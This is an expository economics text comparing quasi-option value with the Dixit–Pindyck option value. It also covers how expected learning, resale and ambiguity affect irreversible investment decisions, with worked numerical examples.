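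Results about financial options can also mislead when applied to projects. A higher interest rate makes a call option more valuable if the dividend rate stays the same. Pindyck makes the same assumption for projects and finds that a higher interest rate raises the threshold. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's growth rate fixed, so a higher interest rate increases the return forgone by waiting and lowers the threshold. In the example with a threshold of twice the cost, raising the interest rate from 4% to 8% moves the threshold to about 2.8 times the cost under Pindyck's assumption and 1.6 times under McDonald and Siegel's. Before using the formula to predict the effect of interest rates, one has to decide which assumption fits the project.

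The formula also depends on how the project's value moves. Geometric Brownian motion assumes that a project worth twice as much has swings twice as large in dollars. *Real Options and Threshold Strategies* (2015) compares this with arithmetic Brownian motion, whose swings stay the same size in dollars. The threshold is then *I* + 1/β, where β comes from a slightly different equation, so the firm adds a fixed amount to the cost instead of multiplying it. For a project that costs 100, with a standard deviation of 20 a year, no average growth and an interest rate of 4%, the threshold is about 171, compared with 200 under geometric Brownian motion. A firm that knows only that its project is "about 20% volatile" cannot tell which threshold applies. If the technology is new, the firm may not know the volatility either.

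### If the firm can sell up

McDonald and Siegel assume that the firm can never recover its money. Abel and Eberly, in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, allow it to sell its equipment, possibly for less than it paid. The firm should buy equipment when the value to it of one more unit is above an upper limit, sell when that value is below a lower limit, and do nothing when it is between the two.

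Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, model a single project that a firm can open and close as often as it likes, recovering a fixed share of the cost each time it closes. The project's value here is what its income would be worth if the firm kept it open forever. Their equations give the following thresholds for a project that costs 100 and does not wear out, with interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%.

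| Share of cost recovered | Open when the project is worth | Close when it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | never |
| 35% | 195 | 19 |
| 50% | 189 | 28 |
| 90% | 152 | 62 |
| 99% | 122 | 82 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

At a resale value of 35%, the average in Kermani and Ma's data, the threshold is 195, compared with 200 for a completely irreversible investment, so treating the investment as completely irreversible is a good approximation. Even a 1% loss on resale raises the threshold from 100 to 122. Davis and Cairns conclude that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with reversible ones. They are right about the kind of behaviour, since any loss on resale creates a range in which the firm should neither open nor close. But a firm that can recover 99% of its money still needs a much smaller margin than one that can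 recover half.

The table probably overstates how much resale helps, because it assumes a fixed resale price. A steel plant, for example, loses resale value just when its owner wants to sell.

Davis and Cairns dispute the common claim, which Pindyck makes in his 2005 paper, that the ordinary NPV rule would be correct if investment were completely reversible. They argue that a firm that could always get all its money back should operate whenever current revenue covers interest and depreciation on the money invested, and close when it does not. Neither volatility nor NPV would then affect the decision. For example, a factory with low sales now and high sales in ten years may have a positive NPV today, but a firm that can buy it at any time for the same price has no reason to do so until its sales cover the interest.

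## Do quasi-option value and real option value measure the same thing?

Quasi-option value and real option value measure different things, as the valley example shows. The valley's quasi-option value is 2, because waiting is worth 13 to an owner who will learn and 11 to one who won't. Its Dixit–Pindyck option value is 1, because an owner who can postpone gets 13 and one who must decide now or never gets 12. Economists argued for several years about whether the two concepts were the same, and some official guidance still confuses them.

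### Fisher's claim

In 1989 Hanemann distinguished the Arrow–Fisher–Henry concept from the option value in Bernanke's work on investment. After Dixit and Pindyck's textbook appeared in 1994, environmental economists began to ask how its option value related to theirs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists would have a "license" to borrow results from the much larger literature on investment, including the theory of call options. In 1998 Coggins and Ramezani also treated the two as identical, according to *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"*.

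Fisher's intuition was that each value depends on the other. The owner benefits from being able to postpone the decision only because she will learn something, and she benefits from learning only because she can still postpone.

His proof starts from Dixit and Pindyck's comparison between a firm that can invest now or later and a firm that must decide now or never. In their factory example, a firm that never builds gets zero. Fisher needed an equivalent of that zero for a tract of land. He used the value of leaving the land alone now and making next period's choice on the basis of averages, which for the valley is 11. (Never developing is worth 10.) His calculation for the valley would therefore be

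max(12, 13) − max(12, 11).

Fisher reasoned that the terms for developing now are the same in both maxima and so cancel in the subtraction, which would leave 13 − 11 = 2, the quasi-option value. But the first maximum is 13 and the second is 12, so the difference is 1. The 12 does not cancel because it is the value of developing now, which an owner who expects to learn nothing would choose.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, this quantity differs from the Dixit–Pindyck value because it allows the uninformed owner to develop later. It is the value of information in the whole problem, which for the valley also happens to be 1.

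### The reply

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and what they call the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting a period later with no new information. For the valley, quasi-option value is 2 and the pure postponement value is 11 − 12 = −1, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 2 − 1 = 1.

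Bernanke's rule for the widget factory has the same structure. The expected mistake of $227 is the factory's quasi-option value, and subtracting the $55 cost of delay leaves the Dixit–Pindyck value of $173 (the figures are rounded). So for any project that is worth doing but better postponed, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the quasi-option value minus the cost of delay.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, partly defended Fisher by suggesting that he may have tacitly assumed the owner would wait even if she expected to learn nothing. The assumption holds for the valley if developed land yields only 4 a period. Fisher's calculation is then max(8, 12) − max(8, 10), the terms for developing now do drop out, and both option values are 2. But the assumption excludes every project that an owner who ignores learning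 would start at once, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry were worried about those projects. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the concepts are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

### The exact relation

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the relation between the two values for all cases. An owner who leaves the valley alone today gets 10 if she can never develop it, 11 if she can develop it next period but learns nothing first, and 13 if she learns before choosing. Traeger calls the increase from 10 to 11 the simple option value, which is the value of being able to develop later without new information. The increase from 11 to 13 is the quasi-option value.

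Suppose that the project has a positive NPV and that waiting is best. The Dixit–Pindyck value is then *V*(wait, learning) − *V*(now). Subtracting and adding back both *V*(wait, no learning) and *V*(never) changes nothing, but it lets us group the terms:

Dixit–Pindyck value = [*V*(wait, learning) − *V*(wait, no learning)] + [*V*(wait, no learning) − *V*(never)] − [*V*(now) − *V*(never)]

= quasi-option value + simple option value − NPV.

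For the valley this is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

Other cases need two adjustments. If the NPV is negative, an owner who had to decide now or never would choose never, so there is no NPV to subtract. And if the sum comes out below zero, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because nobody is obliged to postpone. The general formula is therefore

Dixit–Pindyck value = max(0, quasi-option value + simple option value − max(NPV, 0)).

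| Yield of developed land | NPV of developing now | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a period | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Wait |
| 6 a period | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 7 a period | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | Develop |
| 3 now, 6 next period | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

In the last row, a road will reach the valley next period, so land developed today yields only 3 until then. The Dixit–Pindyck value is larger than the quasi-option value here. An owner who had to decide today would turn the project down and get 10. If she could postpone the project, she would get 11 even without learning anything, because the road will have arrived. Fisher's intuition fails in this case because part of the value of being able to postpone does not come from information.

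### Which number to use

An owner who is already committed to waiting can use quasi-option value to decide how much to pay for research. An owner who is still deciding whether to wait can use the Dixit–Pindyck value. If it is positive, she should postpone. If it is zero, Traeger's rule is to use the ordinary NPV test, developing now if the NPV is positive and never developing if it is negative. The Dixit–Pindyck value is also the most she should pay to keep her choice open. For example, if her building permit expired today, a one-period extension would be worth 1.

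Comparing a project's NPV with its quasi-option value can favour developing now even when waiting is worth more. An analyst might make this mistake after reading that a project's NPV must exceed its option value. Suppose developed land yields 6.4 a period. The NPV is 2.8 and the quasi-option value is 1.8, so the project passes the test, although developing now is worth 12.8 and waiting is worth 13.2. The test omits the simple option value of 1.4, which the owner gains by still being able to develop later. In this example, it gives the wrong answer for any yield between 6 and 6⅔. An NPV below the quasi-option value is still enough to justify waiting.

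Comparing NPV with the Dixit–Pindyck value is worse. The widget factory's NPV of $600 is far above its Dixit–Pindyck value of $173, yet the firm should wait. The $173 is the $773 value of waiting minus the $600 NPV, so the comparison counts the NPV twice. The confusion arises partly because some economists use "option value" for the full value of waiting. In *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, Zhao describes an investment with an NPV of $16 now and a value of $30 if the investor waits a year to decide. Zhao calls the $30 the option value and advises investing only if the NPV is at least as large. That rule is correct for the $30, but anyone who applied it to the Dixit–Pindyck value of $14 would invest too early.

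Adding the two option values is also a mistake. Suppose a construction company offers the owner of the valley a bonus of 1.5 if she develops immediately. She should accept, because she would get 13.5 and waiting is worth 13. But if she started from 11 and added both the quasi-option value of 2 and the Dixit–Pindyck value of 1, she would value waiting at 14 and refuse.

The OECD's chapter on quasi-option value could lead an analyst into these errors. It cites Traeger for the point that the concepts are distinct, but then defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving forever. This is the Dixit–Pindyck value, and the chapter concludes that economists came to recognise the two concepts as the same. It also mentions analyses that use preserving forever as the baseline. For the valley, the chapter's definition gives 1, the definition in those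 analyses gives 3, and Hanemann's gives 2. Anyone who takes a "quasi-option value" from another study should therefore check which baseline that study subtracted, and from what.

### Is quasi-option value any use?

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* argues that quasi-option value has little use in applied work. The Dixit–Pindyck value is standard in finance, where traders call it time value. It is the difference between what an option is worth and what its holder would get by exercising it immediately or, if that would lose money, letting it go. Quasi-option value corresponds only to a rather exotic contract, and a firm can't base a decision on it without adding the simple option value. For the factory, the two add up to $773, the value of waiting, which the firm then compares with the NPV. Under real-options theory, the firm would have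 made this comparison from the start.

Another objection is that quasi-option value does not depend on what a project would earn today. Suppose the factory's first-year sales were $200 higher and nothing else changed. Its NPV would rise to $800, above the $773 from waiting, so the firm should build immediately. The Dixit–Pindyck value would fall to zero, but the quasi-option value would still be $227. The paper adds that quasi-option value requires a fixed date for the later decision, while many environmental choices can be put off indefinitely.

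These are good reasons not to use quasi-option value alone as a decision rule. But the paper goes too far when it calls the $227 the value of a hypothetical investment that generally means nothing in practice. The $227 is also the average loss that the firm avoids by not building when the price falls, and a manager may well want to know that, even if the hypothetical investment (receiving $1,600 next year in exchange for supplying a widget a year forever) sounds pointless. The Dixit–Pindyck value doesn't save any work either. To calculate it, the firm needs the value of waiting with learning and the value of building now, and once it has both it already knows what to do.

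The case for quasi-option value rests on how people carry out appraisals in practice. Fisher and Hanemann observe that analysts tend to replace uncertain amounts with their averages, and Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done this. Adding quasi-option value to the value of waiting corrects such an appraisal only if it already allows for postponement. A planning office that compared developing the valley now with never developing it would also have to add the simple option value, for a total correction of 3.

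Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the most straightforward decision rule, but thinks quasi-option value and simple option value together are probably more useful for showing the trade-off. This seems right, because from a Dixit–Pindyck value of 1 the owner of the valley can see that she should wait, but not how much she is relying on the research. If she knows that learning is worth 2 and delay costs 1, she can see that waiting is worthwhile only if the research provides more than half the value of a perfect answer. A survey that is right four times in five provides exactly half, so it would leave her indifferent.

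The separate figures are especially helpful when the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. That value is zero whether developed land yields 7 or 20 a period, and in both cases the owner should develop now. At a yield of 7, delay costs 2 and learning is worth 1.5, so a payment of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade her to leave the valley alone for another period. At a yield of 20, learning is worth nothing, and the payment would have to be more than 15.

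## Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

The proofs by Arrow, Fisher and Henry cover choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits are proportional to the area developed. In these cases, an owner who goes ahead develops everything, so later information is no use to her.

Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much groundwater to pump or how much carbon dioxide to emit this year. Whatever amount someone picks, she will have some use for later news. Expecting that news is a reason for caution if holding back more today would make it worth more to her, and a reason to use more now if holding back would make it worth less. Economists have found fairly ordinary examples of both.

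### Developing part of the valley

Suppose the owner can develop any share *D* of the valley, and the first acres bring the most benefit. This period's net benefit is *D* − *D*². Next period's will be 2*D* − *D*² if the plant proves useless and −*D*² if it proves useful, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who expects to learn nothing uses the average, which is again *D* − *D*², so she develops half the valley this period and leaves it at half next period.

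If the plant turns out to be useless, an owner who will learn this develops everything next period, for a benefit of 1. If it turns out to be useful, she would like to have no development, but she cannot undo today's share and loses *D*². Today she therefore maximises *D* − *D*² + ½(1) − ½*D*², and the best share is one third. Expecting to learn cuts today's development from a half to a third, so the irreversibility effect can hold even when benefits are curved and the owner chooses how much to develop.

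Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this more generally for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back again. The more informative the news she expects, the less she paves now. If she would want more highways next period whatever she learned, she would have no reason to regret paving, so expecting the news makes no difference to what she does today.

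The proof assumes that paving today affects welfare next period only by limiting how much farmland can remain. Economists call such benefits separable over time. Many problems lack this feature, and Epstein offers a general test for them.

### Epstein's condition

Let *x* be the amount someone keeps back today, and *p* the probabilities she will assign to the possible states of the world when she chooses again. Let *J*(*x*, *p*) be the highest expected benefit she can then obtain. The slope ∂*J*/∂*x* is the value, at that point, of having kept back a little more.

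She doesn't yet know *p*, because it depends on the news. Better information tends to move *p* further from today's probabilities, in one direction or another, although on average it equals them. So the effect of better information depends on how the slope bends as *p* changes:

- If ∂*J*/∂*x* is convex in *p* (its graph bends upwards), spreading out *p* raises its average, and she should keep back more, or at least no less.
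- If ∂*J*/∂*x* is concave in *p* (its graph bends downwards), she should keep back less, or at least no more.
- If it is neither, some kinds of information raise the best *x* and others lower it.

In the half-developed valley, an owner who still thinks the odds are even gains nothing from having kept slightly more land, because half is the share she prefers. She also gains nothing if she learns that the plant is useless, since she will develop everything. If she learns that it is useful, each extra unit of land she kept is worth 1. An extra unit is therefore worth ½ on average with the news and 0 without it, so she should keep more land if she expects the news.

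Keeping back more usually means staying more flexible. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) made this idea precise by comparing positions according to what someone can reach from them, and related flexibility to how much information someone expects. In the notation of *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), *G*(*x*, *z*, *a*) is the set of later positions reachable from *x*, in state of the world *z*, at a cost of no more than *a*. Position *x* is more flexible than *x*′ if *G*(*x*, *z*, *a*) contains *G*(*x*′, *z*, *a*) for every state and every cost. By this definition, an untouched valley is more flexible than a developed one, because its owner can still have either. This does not imply that someone who expects to learn should always choose the more flexible position.

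### A stock to use now or later

Suppose someone owns a fixed stock of something useful. She uses part of it today and will split the rest between two later dates. Only one of those dates will matter, with even odds, and whatever she assigns to the other is wasted. Using an amount *c* at a time that matters gives her a utility of *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ). A higher γ means that each extra unit adds less when she already has plenty. (At γ = 1 the formula is replaced by log *c*.)

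She cannot recover what she uses today. Keeping more leaves her more flexible, since an owner with more left can do anything an owner with less can. The irreversibility effect would therefore imply that she should use less today if she expects to learn which date matters.

If she expects to learn nothing, she splits the remainder *x* equally and half of it is wasted, so she chooses *x* to maximise *u*(1 − *x*) + *u*(*x*/2). If she will learn which date matters before she has to split the remainder, she maximises *u*(1 − *x*) + *u*(*x*), and she should use half now whatever γ is. The table gives the share of the stock she should use today.

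| What she expects before splitting the remainder | γ = ½ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| A forecast that is right four times in five | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Certain knowledge of which date matters | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When γ = ½ she behaves as the irreversibility effect predicts, but when γ = 2, the better the information she expects, the more of an irreplaceable stock she should use today.

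The reason is that, with learning, each unit she keeps now supplies a full unit at the date that matters instead of half a unit. That alone would double the value of keeping another unit. But she will also have twice as much at that date, which divides the value of an extra unit then by 2^γ. Together, these effects multiply the value of keeping another unit by 2^(1−γ), so it rises by 41% at γ = ½, stays the same at γ = 1 and halves at γ = 2.

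Epstein's condition gives the same answer. If *p* is now the probability that the earlier date matters, the slope of *J* is proportional to (*p*^(1/γ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/γ))^γ. This expression equals 1 at certainty for both values of γ considered here. When γ = ½, it is 0.71 at even odds and its graph bends upwards. When γ = 2, it is 2 at even odds and its graph bends downwards, so any informative forecast, even an imperfect one, is a reason to use more today.

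At γ = 2, learning which date matters is worth 1/*x* to an owner who has kept a fraction *x* of the stock. That is 2 if she has kept half and about 1.1 if she has kept nine tenths. The news is worth more to an owner with less left because she gains more from not wasting any of it.

Epstein found this pattern in a saver who will learn about the return on a later investment before deciding how much to put into it. Expecting better information raises her savings today if γ is below 1, lowers them if γ is above 1 and leaves them unchanged at 1. A referee suggested the explanation economists would now give. Better information encourages saving by making it more rewarding, but it also makes the saver better off later, so she can afford to consume more today.

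### A condition for precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious, irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) turn the principle into a question they can answer with a model. If two societies face the same risk from a possibly toxic substance, but only one expects research to reveal more about it, should that society use less of the substance today?

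In their model, damage depends on accumulated use, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. A society uses *c*₁ now and *c*₂ later, and a share δ of what it used earlier is still harmful. Its later utility is *v*(*c*₂ − *h*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)), where *h* is the unknown damage per unit. Research lets society use more later if *h* turns out to be low and less if it turns out to be high. This makes society better off on average, which is a reason to use more today. But it also makes later exposure depend more on the research results, and that extra variability is a reason to use less today.

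The balance depends on two properties of *v*: absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly someone saves in response to a riskier future income. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces use today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, *P* ≥ 2*A*. With the utility function from the stock example, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (1 + γ)/*c*, so the condition holds when γ is at most 1, the same dividing line as before.

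The condition is enough to justify precaution if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. It is also enough for any utility function, including the one above, whose risk tolerance (1/*A*) changes linearly with consumption. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reduces use today under some risks and increases it under others. A general defence of the precautionary principle therefore can't rest on people's attitudes to risk alone.

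So far, the model has let society remove the substance later. When Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that the stock cannot fall faster than it decays naturally, the irreversibility effect appears alongside the other two. In their simulations, research moves the odds of high damage from even to as much as 70:30 in either direction. At γ = ½, the prospect of research this informative cuts today's use from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, the prospect of research affects today's use only if the constraint might bind. At γ = 2 the effects conflict, and a slight improvement in the research can lower or raise today's use, depending on how good the research already is.

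The logarithmic case may explain why several well-known models of climate and the economy in the 1990s found that expecting to learn made little difference to how much countries should cut emissions now. Gollier and colleagues point out that many such models used logarithmic utility, which would produce that result whatever the facts about the climate, unless a constraint binds.

### How common are the exceptions?

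If γ is usually above 1, the prospect of learning may favour caution in only a minority of cases. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100 and note that explaining the high average return on shares would take a value of about 30.

Narain and colleagues think economists have overstated the importance of the exceptions. They note that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so someone may still be right to commit less when it fails. This is true where ∂*J*/∂*x* is neither convex nor concave, because whether to commit less then depends on the particular information. It doesn't apply to the stock at γ = 2, where ∂*J*/∂*x* is concave and Epstein's theorem guarantees the opposite of the irreversibility effect.

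Narain and colleagues' better argument is that γ, in the usual utility function, represents both dislike of risk and reluctance to consume much more at one time than at another. They simulated Epstein's saver with a utility function that separates the two. When she was willing enough to move consumption between periods, learning never reduced her savings, however risk-averse she was, but it sometimes did when she was less willing.

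The stock example supports them. An owner who splits the remainder equally is sure to have half of it at the date that matters, so she faces no risk in what she consumes. With learning, she is sure to have all of it at that date, and her response depends only on how she trades consumption today against consumption later. If γ should be read as describing that trade-off, the estimate of 30 is probably irrelevant, because it comes from how investors respond to risk.

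Narain, Hanemann and Fisher call low substitution between periods a special case, since cost-benefit analysis usually just adds up discounted benefits. That seems fair for one forest in a large economy, where losing the forest hardly changes what other goods are worth. It is less convincing for a stock on which people's whole standard of living depends. Their 2007 paper, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, still lists low substitution as a case where the effect fails. A working paper version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, adds that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility, which it does for the stock at γ = ½ but not at γ = 2.

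Narain and colleagues also dispute one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must order machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers after learning more. Unless workers can easily replace machines, expecting to learn leads the firm to order more machinery. They reply that the larger plant is more flexible in this case, because extra workers produce more in it and the firm can vary its output over a wider range once it knows the price. If workers can easily replace machines, a smaller plant gives the wider range and the firm orders less machinery, so it moves towards flexibility in both cases.

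This account of flexibility is sensible, but it makes the irreversibility effect less useful. The prospect of learning leads the firm in the model to invest more in machinery it cannot get rid of. Because the larger commitment may count as the flexible one under this rule, the rule doesn't help someone decide whether to commit less today.

### When undoing is possible but costly

Even when benefits simply add up, the effect may not hold if the owner can pay to undo her choice. Suppose she must again develop all of the valley or none of it, but developed land yields 6 this period and 3 next period, and restoring the valley costs 1.5. The untouched valley yields 5 now and 10 or 0 later, as before.

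| Plan | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone today | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + ½(10) + ½(3) = 11.5 |
| Develop today | 6 + 5 − 1.5 = 9.5 | 6 + ½(10 − 1.5) + ½(3) = 11.75 |

An owner who expects to learn nothing should leave the valley alone, because if she developed it, her best plan would be to restore it next period, at a cost greater than the 1 she gains today. An owner who expects to learn should develop, because she will pay for restoration only if the valley proves valuable, at an average cost of 0.75. Here the prospect of learning favours the less flexible choice, although the owner is risk-neutral and simply adds up her benefits.

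In a discussion paper version of *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler (2002) proves that more information may raise or lower development today when each acre can be restored at a fixed cost. Mäler suggests this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate damage calls for deeper cuts in emissions now.

### What "we will know more later" implies

If a step is all or nothing and irreversible, the prospect of learning can only weaken the case for taking it now, though the losses from delay may still outweigh the benefit of waiting to learn. If people can choose how far to go, and today's choice matters later only by limiting their options, they should commit less now than they would if they didn't expect to learn more.

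Outside these cases, the statement supports neither side until someone specifies what people will learn and how they will use it. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) show that the answer is generally ambiguous and identify all the specifications of their model that give a definite one. These include the classic examples, so a reader who knows only those would overestimate how often the answer is clear. Gollier and Treich accept that the irreversibility effect fits the intuition behind precaution, but conclude that a general rule to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a "weak economic basis".

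A firm can also be very uncertain today without expecting to learn more. If Epstein's firm will hear nothing about prices before it hires its workers, its order for machinery depends only on the average price, so a wider spread of possible prices around the same average does not change the order. The spread matters only if the firm will learn something about prices in time to adjust its hiring.

The loss from getting today's choice wrong also varies. In the stock example, an owner who ignores the coming news when deciding what to use today, but acts on it afterwards, loses the equivalent of about 3% of her stock, whether γ is ½ or 2. If she never received the news, she would need 33% more stock at γ = ½, and 46% more at γ = 2, to be as well off as with it. An owner of the original valley who ignores the coming news can't correct her choice afterwards, because by then she has developed everything.

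## What if the probabilities themselves are unknown?

Every calculation so far has needed a probability. The owner of the valley had even odds that the plant would prove useful, and Fisher and Hanemann chose the one-in-four chance that the wild corn of Jalisco would ever bring a benefit. For a plant that nobody has studied, there may be no record to estimate a probability from. Economists speak of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), when nobody can assign a single probability to the outcomes. They use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known.

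In the models, not knowing the probabilities is sometimes a further reason to wait, but it can also lead a cautious owner to develop immediately.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) discusses a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A winning bet pays 10. People typically prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite.

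In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does explain them. Someone who follows the maxmin rule keeps a whole set of probabilities, Δ, and values each act *f* at its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set:

*U*(*f*) = min over *q* in Δ of E_*q*[*u*(*f*)].

She then chooses the act with the highest value. In her set for the urn, black has a probability of one third and red has a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds. The bet on black is worth 3.3 to her and the bet on red is worth nothing. "Red or yellow" is worth 6.7 whatever the probability of red, and "black or yellow" is worth 3.3.

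She values the bet on red as if the urn held no red balls, and the bet on "black or yellow" as if it held no yellow ones. These two assumptions can't both be true, so the rule differs from holding a single pessimistic belief about the urn, although in many investment problems it leads to the same choices.

### The valley with unknown odds

Let *p* be the chance that the untouched valley will be worth 10 next period. Waiting and learning is worth 5 + 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 11 + 4*p*, and developing now is worth 12 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* is one quarter.

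Suppose the owner thinks *p* could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. At worst, waiting is worth 11.8, so under the maxmin rule she develops the valley immediately and irreversibly, even though waiting is better for nearly every value in that range. The rule leads her to develop because development is the only plan whose result doesn't depend on *p*.

A milder rule would usually reverse this decision. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, a 2019 paper on real options, values an opportunity at a weighted average of its worst and best expected values. The paper treats the weight on the worst, α, as a measure of how much someone dislikes ambiguity. With the range above, the owner would develop now only if α were more than about 0.93.

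Now suppose that the preserved valley yields a sure 5 a period, while developed land will yield either 9 or 1 a period. The owner will find out which before next period, even if she waits. If *p* is now the chance of 9, developing is worth 2 + 16*p* and waiting is worth 10 + 4*p*.

| Chance that development yields 9 | Develop now | Wait and learn | Lead of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13.2 | 12.8 | −0.4 |
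| 0.6 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 |

An owner who is sure the chance is 0.7 should develop. If she thinks it could be as low as 0.6, she should wait under the maxmin rule, and if it could be as low as 0.4, waiting is better by 3.2.

Ambiguity makes the owner wait here mainly because it makes her pessimistic about the project. None of the increase from 0.8 to 3.2 comes from learning. If she waited and learned nothing, she would get 10.8 at a chance of 0.6 and 10 at a chance of 0.4, so the quasi-option value is 1.6 in both cases. At 0.6, delay alone would leave her 0.8 worse off. At 0.4, she no longer thinks development is worth doing, because she would do better by leaving the valley alone forever, which would give her 10.

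### Lower value, longer wait

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; final version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki compare ambiguity with risk using an example they describe as essentially Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory. We can make the same comparison with Dixit and Pindyck's figures: a cost of $1,600, a price of $200 now, and a price of $300 or $100 from next year.

| | Build now | Wait a year | Lead of waiting |
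|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | $600 | $773 | $173 |
| More risk: prices of $350 or $50, even odds | $600 | $1,023 | $423 |
| Ambiguity: chance of a rise may be as low as 40% | $400 | $618 | $218 |

More risk leaves the value of building now unchanged but raises the value of waiting, because a firm that waits can gain from a higher price and avoid building at a lower one. Ambiguity reduces both values, but it reduces the value of building now by more. The unknown odds affect only the possible gains of a firm that waits, while a firm that builds now may also end up with a factory worth less than it cost. Risk and ambiguity therefore both delay investment, but risk raises the amount a firm would pay for the opportunity to invest, while ambiguity lowers it.

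Nishimura and Ozaki had earlier found the opposite effect on timing in a model of job search, where ambiguity about future offers makes a worker accept a job sooner. They explain that accepting a job ends the worker's uncertainty, whereas investing exposes a firm to it.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004; final version 2011) brings the two results together. In its example, an investor can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today, and the project's value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. Money received one period later is worth only a fifth as much to the investor. After one rise, the project is worth 150 and investing gains 5. After a second rise, investing would gain 80. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the chance of a rise could be as low as one quarter, waiting is worth 4,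 so she invests after the first rise. Ambiguity cuts the value of the whole opportunity from 0.8 to 0.25 but brings the investment forward. The discounting is extreme, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

The investor in this example receives a known amount when she invests, so only the value of waiting is ambiguous, as in the original valley. Miao and Wang prove that ambiguity then always speeds up the decision. If the payoff after investing is ambiguous too, the value of investing and the value of waiting both fall, and either can fall more. For a project whose profit each period is an independent draw from an unknown distribution, they find that the value of investing falls more, so the investor delays.

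With extreme ambiguity, the investor thinks any distribution of profits is possible, and waiting loses all its option value. She goes back to the ordinary NPV rule, calculated with the lowest possible profits. The same is true of the original valley. If *p* could be zero, waiting is worth 11, the same as it would be to an owner who expected to learn nothing.

Miao and Wang apply the same reasoning to a firm that is losing money and may close. Ambiguity about its future profits makes it close earlier, while ambiguity about what it would get by closing makes it stay open longer.

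Executives' share options provide some evidence on the case of a settled payoff, since exercising one yields shares with a known market price. Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found that executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile and tended to exercise them early when ambiguity was higher. This is what the theory predicts, although they had to estimate ambiguity statistically because they could not observe what the executives believed.

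### Carrying a set of probabilities through time

With more than two periods, the maxmin rule can give conflicting advice at different dates. Riedel's *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (2007) shows this with an asset that moves up or down twice. The owner can sell it after the first move, for 3 if it went up or 1 if it went down. If she holds it to the end, she gets 6 if the two moves differ and nothing if they are the same. She believes the moves are independent and have the same chance of being upward, but that chance may be either one third or two thirds. Suppose she can also sell today for 2.5.

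If she plans everything in advance, she should hold to the end. The chance that the two moves differ is four ninths under either probability, so holding is worth 2.67, more than the 2.5 she would get by selling immediately. But if the first move is up, the worst case is that another upward move has a chance of two thirds. Holding is then worth 2, so she would sell for 3. If the first move is down, the worst case is that an upward move has a chance of one third. Holding is again worth 2, and she would hold. If she foresees these choices, waiting is worth only ⅓(3) + ⅔(2) = 2.33 today, so she should sell immediately.

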